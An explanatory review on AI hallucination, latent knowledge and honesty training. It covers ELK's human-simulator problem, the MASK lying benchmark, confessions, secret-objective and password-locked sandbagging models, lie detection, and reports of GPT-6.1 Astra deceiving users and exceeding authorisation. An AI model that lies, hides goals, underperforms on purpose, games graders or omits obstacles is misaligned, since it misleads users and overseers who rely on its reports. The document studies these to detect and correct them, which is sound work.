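Perceptual questions are about what is in view, such as whether a door is open. Memory questions require the model to track changes, for instance by following a long list of chess moves without a board. Causal questions are about what would happen next, such as which squares a flood would reach. Some questions about the gridworlds and terminal records have no definite answer, and the correct response is to state that. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for four models.

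| | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: perceptual | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Grid: memory | 5.9 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 17.2 |
| Grid: causal | 25.3 | 25.2 | 47.4 | 29.0 |
| Grid: no definite answer | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Chess: perceptual | 0.0 | 22.7 | 34.7 | 51.3 |
| Chess: memory | 0.0 | 2.1 | 54.2 | 91.7 |
| Chess: causal | 1.0 | 48.0 | 34.0 | 53.0 |
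| Terminal: perceptual | 0.9 | 9.5 | 57.1 | 35.2 |
| Terminal: memory | 2.8 | 10.2 | 49.1 | 34.3 |
| Terminal: causal | 0.9 | 10.4 | 56.6 | 35.9 |
| Terminal: no definite answer | 23.1 | 39.4 | 73.1 | 47.1 |

Liu and colleagues say that frontier models have nearly solved perception. Their gridworld results support this better than their chess results, where Claude Opus 4.6 got almost a quarter of the perceptual questions wrong. However, some of those chess questions ask whether a piece is defended, which takes more than reading the board. The results also depend heavily on whether a model can write out its reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 0.3 per cent of the chess questions wrong with reasoning and 48.3 per cent without it. Models without reasoning had only 256 tokens for their answers, so part of this gap reflects the token limit. But Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on the causal gridworld questions with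 extended reasoning, getting 25.2 per cent wrong, compared with 20.1 per cent without it.

The paper concludes that hallucination is fundamentally a failure of world modelling. This follows partly from its definition of hallucination, since any false answer contradicts the reference world, whatever caused it. The terminal results suggest a second cause. GPT-5.5 was wrong on less than 3 per cent of the perceptual, memory and causal questions, but it gave a definite answer to almost a quarter of the questions that had none. This pattern looks more like the guessing of Kalai and colleagues' test-taker than the lack of a world model.

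### What search and databases change

Search can give a model facts that its weights don't store or store imprecisely. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But when a search finds nothing useful, accuracy grading still rewards a guess. Suppose a customer asks the wholesaler's assistant about brackets, and the ledger has no entry for them. If the assistant has learned in training that a number always scores higher than "I don't know", it will give a number.

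A model can also misuse the text it receives. HalluWorld tests this step separately from search by giving the model written information directly. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4 per cent of the time without a notice board and 42.0 per cent of the time with one, even though the notice was accurate. In another, strong models partly deferred to a signpost that contradicted what they could see. When Liu and colleagues added a second description of the chess position with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3 to 4.0 per cent, although the correct board was still provided.

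A system connected to an explicit store therefore still has to look up the right entry, read it correctly and use it instead of whatever the network would otherwise have produced. *Factuality Evaluation Using Reasoning and World Modeling* (Vashistha, 2026) proposes research on how language models store and update facts, with the aim of pairing a model with an explicit knowledge source.

### Which errors each remedy would remove

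Claude Fable 5.1's results on AA-Omniscience show roughly how much each remedy could help. If the model had a complete store of the answers and used it perfectly, its score would rise from 43 to 100. If it instead abstained exactly when it would have been wrong, its score would rise to 67. The store would help more on this test because every question has a recorded answer.

An explicit store is the better remedy for errors about recorded facts that the network stores imprecisely, such as Shearer's birthplace or the titles of an author's books. Changing the reward would help with these only when the model is unsure, and then the model would say "I don't know" rather than give the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a model that is 95 per cent sure that Shearer is British should say so even if a wrong answer loses 9 points, because it expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

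An explicit store of facts has no entry for a fact that nobody has recorded, and the model's reward determines whether it then guesses or says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It consists of a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and a rule to say "I don't know" to everything else. The database makes the system useful, but the rule keeps it from inventing answers. An explicit store does make the rule easier to follow, because a missing entry is easy to detect, whereas a network has to estimate its own uncertainty.

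A language model needs better computation to avoid miscounting letters or making wrong predictions about a flood. A record of the current state can help, as can a program that updates it, but a larger collection of facts would not. Rewarding the model for declining to answer would help to the extent that it can detect when its computation is unreliable.

Popular misconceptions are hard to correct with either a penalty for wrong answers or a database. A network that has learned a misconception from thousands of pages may be confident enough to state it under any reasonable penalty, and a database compiled from the same pages would contain it too. Neither remedy helps when a model confidently represents the right answer but states something else.

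## Whether an accurate world model would make a system honest

A network that represents the right answer might give a different one because it gains something by deceiving people. It could also do so without intending to deceive, if training taught it to answer from something other than what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes how the second case could happen. Latent knowledge is information that a system has and uses but does not report.

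### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an automated vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system includes a predictor, a network that takes the video so far from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video that model scores highly.

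People can't follow most of these action sequences, so they judge by the video. The video shows the diamond on its pedestal if the vault stops a thief, but also if the thief leaves a fake diamond or tampers with the camera, so the search doesn't favor the plan that keeps the real diamond safe. Adding cameras would help until the system found a plan that made the diamond look safe on all of them.

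The predictor has to represent the doctoring somehow to predict that a doctored camera will keep showing a diamond. Christiano and his co-authors therefore imagine adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in words. Developers can only train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

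Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The person is right in every training case, so the two give the same answers. When the system later finds a plan that fools people, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If the trainers had made mistakes, the simulator would fit the training data better than the translator, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

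The predictor's world model is equally accurate in both cases. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They don't claim that training would usually produce the simulator.

### Why the human answer may be easier to learn

Christiano had already put the difficulty in formal terms. Suppose a person and an AI both receive an observation ω, such as the video. The person's world model consists of possible states s, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives what one would observe in each state. The AI has its own states s′, distribution P′ and function O′. A function called Answer takes a question q and a belief in human terms, and returns an answer in words. The person's answer is then

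HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The intended answer starts from the AI's belief and uses a correspondence c to translate it into human terms:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a person thinks that a thief has a 1 per cent chance of taking the diamond, and that one successful thief in a hundred would fake the video perfectly. After seeing the diamond on the video, the person puts the chance that it is gone at

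(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

so the human answer is that the diamond is almost certainly safe. The AI might recognise a faint flicker in the same video as the mark of a looped recording. Its own states may describe circuits and light rather than diamonds and thieves, but c translates them into "the diamond is gone", and that is the intended answer.

To give the intended answer, a network has to learn c, which may be complicated because it has to specify which of the AI's states count as a diamond, a tree or a sick person. The human answer requires P and O instead. A human world model isn't simple either, but people probably arrived at theirs by looking for simple ideas that predict what they see. A system that already models the same world may therefore need little extra information to describe the human model, and there is no similar reason to expect c to be short. If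 training favours simple solutions, it might favour the human answer even when the trainers never make a mistake.

Christiano called this argument shaky and had no precise way to compare the two. For some questions, c would be easy to write. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, a short program could check those points for the diamond and return "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country".

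Christiano also considered using imperfect fakes to tell the two kinds of answer apart. If a fake video is slightly flawed, a person notices that something is wrong. As the fake improves, the person's answer suddenly changes from "gone" to "safe", though almost nothing in the vault has changed. The intended answer remains "gone". Developers might penalise such jumps in training, but he couldn't find a reliable way to define which of the AI's own states are close to each other.

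### Concepts with no human counterpart

Sometimes the person has no words for what the AI represents. Suppose the AI models individual bacteria and the person has never heard of them. The correspondence can map some states of Alice's lungs to "sick" and others to "well", but it loses the other information about the bacteria. If she carries an unusual strain that won't make her ill, neither word quite fits. Christiano thought it would be better for the AI to convey some of this complication than to force the answer into "sick" or "well".

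The lost information could be important. In a more extreme example, an AI's plan includes tiny machines that people have no concept of and that could easily overpower them. If someone asks whether people are still in control, a faithful translation into human terms might be "yes". Christiano was still tentatively optimistic, because events that people can't understand are only a problem if they have consequences that people can understand, and people could ask about those consequences. If the harm would take decades to appear, an AI that planned it must have reasoned about the distant future, and people could ask about that reasoning too. This reply assumes that the reporter answers such questions honestly.

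### What correct feedback can guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the mismatch in concepts by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. It also assumes that the AI is never wrong about what it directly observes. Under these assumptions, it proves what training on people's feedback can and can't achieve.

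They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for an agent's decision (here its answer) and its utility (here its training reward). Arrows into the decision show what the agent can observe, and arrows into the utility show what the reward depends on. Suppose an AI receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess. But the developers have no record of the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

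Let Y be the variable that the question is about. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model A, given what it observes:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every value ŷ.

A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time makes an honest but wrong decision when the linesman is wrong. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He is also honest, but his error comes from a bad model rather than bad information.

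This is a lenient definition of honesty. If a chatbot assigns every date the same probability of being someone's birthday and states one as fact, it counts as honest because no other date is more probable. Friedl and colleagues interpret each question as a request for the agent's best guess, and note that other interpretations would need a different definition.

Their first result builds on earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt, which proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a wide range of changes must have learned an accurate causal model. Suppose such an agent's observations are enough to settle a question, so that the true model gives the right answer a probability of 1. Once the agent's own model is accurate enough to give that answer a probability above 50 per cent, it becomes the agent's best guess, so the honest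 answers are exactly the truthful ones.

This doesn't guarantee that the agent will give its best guess. Like the trainer who shares common misconceptions, an evaluator whose mistakes are predictable rewards the agent for repeating them. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that behaves optimally in such training is dishonest. A better world model makes this problem worse, because it helps the agent predict more of the evaluator's mistakes.

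The theorem behind the paper's title concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in a training set, but would miss a subtle, deliberately hidden bug. An agent that predicts whether the code works and one that predicts the engineer's label earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method does not favor either agent when they do equally well, it may produce the one that predicts the label.

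The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that training may produce such an agent, but not that this is likely. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training could produce any agent that fits the data. Under that assumption, training could obviously produce a bad one. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though Christiano's argument gives some reason to worry about which ones. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internals as well as its answers. The result about predictable mistakes doesn't assume indifference, but it applies only to agents that behave optimally, which real networks rarely do.

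Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI. But his Predictor would learn from fixed data rather than from an evaluator's verdicts, so the theorems about evaluators don't seem to apply to it directly.

### A translator with the wrong dictionary

Even if developers could guarantee that a reporter always translates from the predictor without distortion, it could still mislead them, because training also determines which part of the predictor each word refers to. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns something to each of its terms. "The diamond is in the vault" might be false if "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of the diamond, but true if it refers to the representation of an egg. The only evidence about the right interpretation comes from the trainers' answers, so training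 will tend to produce whichever interpretation makes the largest number of those answers true.

This can happen even with an explicit record. For example, the wholesaler's ledger might have coded column headings, so that a new assistant has to learn from the manager's answers which column shows the stock of hinges. The ledger correctly shows 40 boxes, but the manager believes there are 60. If the column for brackets happens to show 60, the assistant may conclude that it is the column for hinges and faithfully report the stock of hinges from the wrong column.

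Further questions should expose this mistake, because the stocks of hinges and brackets won't keep changing together. But a reporter could also work out how the trainer would answer each question, and then construct an interpretation that makes those answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that such an interpretation exists for any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, but a predictor might not contain enough parts to supply one in every case. Either way, such a reporter would still be a human simulator, because its answers would depend on what the trainer believes.

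### When a network has beliefs

These arguments assume that the network has beliefs to report. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take seriously the possibility that it has none. But they reject some sceptics' argument that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict text. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still keep track of the truth in many matters because doing so is useful.

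They propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief, all of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The first is accuracy on subjects where the network should know the answer. The others are:

- **Coherence:** the representation should respect logic and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. A network that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.
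- **Uniformity:** researchers should be able to read the representation in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the network should use the representation, in the way one would use a belief, to decide what to write.

Experiments show that a probe can meet one condition, such as accuracy or coherence, without reliably detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' coherence-based method also performed poorly on negation. These failures might be due to the probes rather than the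 networks, since a network could represent truth in a way that the probes missed.

Some evidence also counts against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true statements from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence because better methods might find a pattern that covers both.

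Researchers can test whether a network uses a belief by changing how the network represents it and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a network advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers make it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief. But a network can use a belief without reporting it. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help a network deceive people as much as they would help it tell the truth.

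Economists can give people a reason to report their beliefs accurately. For example, they might ask someone for the probability x of an event, then pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70 per cent likely expects 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain it will happen. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Developers can reward a model during training, but Friedl and colleagues add that people want it to stay honest afterwards, when honest answers no longer earn a reward.

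Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs also have to be stable over time. Marcus wants a world model to be persistent and stable, so a network could have beliefs by their standard without having the kind of model he wants.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, avoid the question of internal representations by treating a model's belief as what it consistently answers when nobody gives it a reason to lie. They then check whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each based on a claim that people can verify, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. (It was 11.4 per cent.)

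For each example, the model first gets a prompt that encourages it to make a false statement, such as a request for a press statement that would be more convincing if the facts were different. It is then asked about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no claims, it also gets two indirect questions to check for consistency. Another language model identifies the answer each response commits to, and an ordinary program compares them. The response to the first prompt counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It doesn't count as a lie if the model avoids the question or has no consistent belief.

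Most of the models the researchers tested lied more than a third of the time. Among the models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (27 per cent) and Grok 2 most often (63 per cent), with GPT-4o at 45 per cent. No model in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of the examples. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may be a poor guide to current ones.

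Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models trained with different amounts of computing power. The rank correlation between computing power and accuracy was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two put the models in exactly the same order. The correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60. Larger models were therefore more accurate but tended to lie more often. The scoring may explain some of the increase in lying, because it counts a model as lying only if its neutral answers are consistent, and larger models were more likely to give consistent ones. Even so, the results don't support the idea that more knowledge automatically makes a model honest.

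The models' preferences did seem to be related to their honesty. The researchers estimated how much each model valued honest actions, such as returning a lost wallet, compared with dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honest actions lied less often, though this correlation doesn't show that the preferences caused the difference.

Two checks suggest that the benchmark can distinguish lies from honest answers, though imperfectly. When the researchers scored 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86 per cent of the time. They also removed the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether its earlier statements were true. Its answers matched the benchmark's results in 84 per cent of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth.

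These statements may not all be lies in the ordinary sense. The researchers tried to choose realistic situations where a false statement could mislead someone, but they didn't separately check whether each model intended to deceive. A model that writes a false press statement may be following its instructions without any aim of its own, though the statement can still mislead its readers.

The benchmark also misses some kinds of dishonesty. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators explained that a model that evaded every question would get a lying rate of zero, even if it misled people by leaving things out. A human simulator could also pass, because MASK can only detect a model that changes its answer under pressure. If the simulator always said what people would believe, it would give the same answer with and without pressure, and MASK would treat that answer as its belief even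 if it knew otherwise.

### What a readable record adds

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one kind of example in MASK in which the model receives the relevant facts in a private instruction that also encourages it to tell the user something false. The model doesn't have to recall these facts from its weights, and anyone with access to the instruction could read them. But Ren and colleagues found that no one kind of pressure accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so making the facts explicit evidently didn't stop models from lying.

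Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. For simplicity, they assume that the vault's predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. One node might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. Even with this explicit world model, the reporter can learn to simulate a person instead of translating from the graph. They expect the messier computations of a real network to make the problem harder, if anything.

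Marcus could reply that nobody needs a learned reporter if the graph is well labelled. If a node is reliably labelled "diamond in the room", people can read the label themselves. The wholesaler could likewise have ordinary program code print the number from the ledger, so the assistant would have no chance to subtract 20 boxes. This is an advantage of explicit models. Developers can make the report faithful by design when a question matches a single entry, and an auditor can compare other reports with the model.

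Many questions can't be answered from a single entry. A customer who asks whether the warehouse can supply enough hinges for a hotel by Friday needs an answer that combines stock, deliveries and existing orders. If a language model chooses the entries and writes the answer, it could leave out a late delivery without contradicting anything in the ledger. Similarly, a large graph of the vault might contain thousands of nodes that bear on the diamond's safety, but no single node that settles whether it is safe.

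The record can also be wrong for the same reason as people's judgement. If a program updates the diamond's entry from the camera's video, a doctored video will produce a false entry, and a faithful report of that entry would be no better than the human simulator's answer. If the network that chooses the vault's actions can recognise the tampering, the information that matters is in the network and not in the record.

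The record may not be what the system believes. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant learns from suppliers' emails that a leak has ruined 15 of the 40 boxes of hinges. It doesn't change the ledger, but it starts to reorder as though only 25 were left. When it tells a customer that there are 40, its report matches the ledger, so an auditor who compares the two will find nothing wrong. But by Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, the assistant now believes there are 25. The auditor would have to look at the reorders or inside the network to discover this.

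## Whether honesty can be trained

When nobody can read what a system believes, the simplest option is to ask it, but that only helps if the system answers honestly. In November and December 2025, three teams published experiments in training language models to report their own errors, rule violations or hidden goals.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method called confessions. A model first answers the user as usual, then receives a further message requesting a report on that answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything the model was unsure about. A separate grading model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated doesn't lose that reward by admitting it.

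In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which can fool a grader that doesn't count carefully. It then wrote in its confession that it had not met the word counts.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why a model might confess to a grader it could presumably fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader. Training then favours the trick. A false denial might also fool the confession grader half the time. But an honest admission is easy to write, and easy to check because it shows the grader where to look. If the confession grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick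 earns more reward than denying it.

This argument depends on the rewards being separate. Suppose the trick earned 1 point, and the grader gives another point for any answer it accepts as honest. If it accepts 90 per cent of admissions and 50 per cent of denials, the expected total is 1.9 points for admitting the trick and 1.5 for denying it. If admitting the trick forfeited the original point, the expected total for an admission would fall to 0.9, while a denial would still yield 1.5.

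OpenAI tested the idea by grading both the answers and the confessions with the same weak grader, which was bad at counting words. As training went on, the model got better at tricking the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations.

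Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. An independent replication attempt on a much smaller model also found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. Barak and colleagues describe another test in which the model would supposedly not be put into use if it scored above 50 per cent, which gave it a reason to answer questions badly on purpose. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly give that reason.

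Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with chains of thought in tests where a monitoring program had to detect whether something like a hint had influenced an answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some tests the confession helped. These tests weren't ideal for confessions, which are meant to report broken rules. Confessions also answer only the questions developers thought to ask, so they may miss unexpected problems that a chain of thought could reveal. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

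Training can also make the chain of thought more informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method for training models to write reasoning that reflects what influenced their answers. The paper reports that a monitor's score, which rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms, rose from 35 to 70 per cent for the largest model tested and from 35 to 61 per cent for the smallest.

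### Whether there was dishonesty to correct

In an online discussion, a researcher behind the Anthropic experiments described below questioned whether OpenAI had made its model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the extra training, and in the tests it had a reason to misbehave but no obvious reason to deny it afterwards. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed the cases where the model had failed to confess before that training and found no deliberate omissions. The training may therefore have made confessions more thorough without making them more honest.

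OpenAI's researchers accepted that this was possible but didn't rule out a gain in honesty. They pointed to the word-count experiment, where the model learned to trick the grader without anyone intending it to, yet confessed more often. But they didn't repeat that experiment without rewarding the confessions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reward. A better test would start with a model that lies when questioned.

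In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 long tasks, each with a second, secret objective. In one, it tutored a user while trying to get their email address. In another, it booked flights for conference visitors and had to choose American Airlines even when other options were far cheaper. The researchers instructed it to keep the objective secret, and when they asked afterwards whether it had one, it always denied it.

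They then trained the model on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, it gave a wrong answer. In all of them, the user asked whether the answer had been true, and the model replied honestly. None of the conversations involved a hidden objective, but the retrained model nearly always admitted to having one in the long tasks. It made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of the runs without a secret objective. Li and colleagues summarise this with a common measure of detection,

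F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that were correct and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. F₁ rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of the objectives, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, supplying the model with an innocent cover story didn't reduce that share.

The training changed only what the model reported, not how successfully it carried out its hidden objectives. OpenAI likewise presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

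### Practising honesty where the model would lie

Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 both to give wrong answers and to admit that they were wrong. When they supplied ready-made wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its secret objective in any task. The original model already judged its own answers correctly 99 per cent of the time in these conversations, so training on admissions alone had almost nothing to correct. Training the model only to give false answers reduced that figure to 72 per cent, which left more for training on admissions to correct.

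The Anthropic researcher concluded that honesty training carries over to new situations only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise be dishonest. A model that already says elephants are larger than mice won't become more honest by practising that answer.

Another variation separated honesty from accuracy. Li and colleagues chose questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer, and took this as evidence that it believed the wrong answer. When they trained the model to correctly call those answers false, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. When they trained it to incorrectly call them true, which matched its apparent belief, much of the improvement came back.

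This is the best evidence so far that training can act on honesty separately from accuracy. The distinction also complicates labelling the training data, because a developer who grades every report against the right answer will sometimes train the model to contradict what it believes. To avoid this, the developer needs to know what the model believes as well as what is true.

The experiment has an important weakness, though. The secret objective was part of the model's instructions, so admitting to it also meant disobeying them. The training made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow its developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, with the rate falling from 72 to 61 per cent. Li and colleagues think this decline in obedience probably contributed to the admissions but doubt that it was the main cause. They also warn that a model may not be able to describe a goal it acquired in training.

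A model can also confess to something that isn't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured confessions in 14 models with implanted quirks. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control model without an implanted quirk still produced a specific, incriminating "confession", so an auditor who only counted confessions would have been misled. The question largely determined the details of that confession.

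### Anthropic's five dishonest models

OpenAI and Li and colleagues each tested one main method. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on the same five cases, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. It counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, even without intent to deceive.

| Case | What the model does |
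|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose |
| Password lock | Gets mathematics problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret side constraint | Follows encrypted instructions but denies knowing of any |
| Hidden goal | Exploits flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, but conceals this |
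| MASK | Contradicts facts it knows when playing a role that gives it a reason to |

An ordinary version of Claude already behaved this way under harm pressure and in MASK. Researchers had trained the other three models to do so. For harm pressure, MASK and the password lock, Wang and colleagues checked that the model answered correctly without the pressure or with the password.

The team didn't allow any method to use labelled examples from the five cases, because developers most need honest answers about things they can't check themselves, and they wouldn't have labels for those. So the team trained the models on other conversations where something encouraged deception. In one, an assistant had instructions to play down car safety problems, and a driver asked whether its reassurance about a grinding noise from the brakes had been honest. In the training response, the assistant admitted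 that it had not.

This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty brought it to 65 per cent. Training on unrelated material such as computer code or web text was clearly less effective, so the improvement didn't come only from the models forgetting what they had learned about lying.

Results varied widely around this average. The best method reached about 80 per cent or more for harm pressure, MASK and the secret side constraint. With the password lock, it recovered 58 per cent of the model's performance with the password. The worst results were for the hidden goal, where honesty training reached 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for prompting alone. This case is the most like a real audit, because the questions are about the model's own aims. But nobody knows how much the model can report about its aims, so even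 a perfectly honest model might not score 100 per cent.

More elaborate methods did worse. Adding random noise to the activations helped only with the password lock. Pushing the activations in an "honest" direction helped somewhat, but less than training did.

Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate mode in which the model would always be honest while keeping all its knowledge. They trained it to write in a peculiar formal style in this mode, with pictures made of punctuation marks. The model still sometimes lied in this mode, and the honesty training also made its ordinary mode more honest, so the two weren't really separate. Confessions rely partly on a similar hope that a model will treat a channel with its own rewards differently from its ordinary answers.

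A later method, *Split Personality Training* (2026), separates the modes more strictly by putting the honest mode in a small set of additional weights. Developers switch these weights off when the model is answering users, so the honesty training can't harm its ordinary answers. But the honest mode still relies on the original network, so separation alone doesn't prevent it from picking up the network's dishonest habits.

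### Asking a model whether it lied

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect their own lies. They measured this by the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Showing a model a transcript of its own response and asking whether it contained falsehoods scored 0.82. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Steering the activations scored 0.54, and the team dropped probes because a first attempt went badly.

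The score of 0.82 is surprisingly good, since researchers had trained three of these models to lie or conceal something. The models gave false answers in one context and identified them as false in another, which suggests that their training had not made them defend the lies consistently. Wang and colleagues caution that they made little effort to create models that would do so. A model with its own reasons to lie might be more consistent.

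A detector also has to avoid too many false alarms. Most of the detectors flagged about 5 per cent of Claude's responses to ordinary requests. If one response in 1,000 were a lie and the detector caught every lie, only about one flagged response in 50 would be a lie. The real proportion could be higher, because some of the flagged responses contained errors. The team's definition counts an error as a lie if the model can recognise it. The team was unsure whether the detectors were good enough for this kind of monitoring.

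*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already censor certain subjects instead of models trained to lie. Here too, how well lie detection worked depended on the wording of the question and the model being asked, so the researchers had to use a development set to choose a method for each model before the final test.

### What newer commercial models report

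These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The evidence about newer commercial models is less detailed, but it shows that honesty doesn't reliably improve from one version to the next.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some of them didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

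Missing information probably doesn't explain these false reports. A model that has just carried out a task usually has a record of its actions in the text it is working from, although it may lose track during a long task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become better at completing tasks instead of stopping early. Perhaps training it to persist also taught it to report success too readily, but OpenAI was still looking for the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to keep the underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. It apparently thought training could fix the problem.

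OpenAI's system cards now cover such behaviour separately from factual mistakes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on hallucinations and another on deceiving users. The second includes tests of deception about coding work and of how the model handles a broken search tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has a page on "blocker deception". According to that card, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

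A model can mislead someone by leaving out an obstacle, without writing a false sentence, and the MASK benchmark wouldn't count this as a lie. Confessions are better suited to this problem because graders reward them for covering every instruction and uncertainty.

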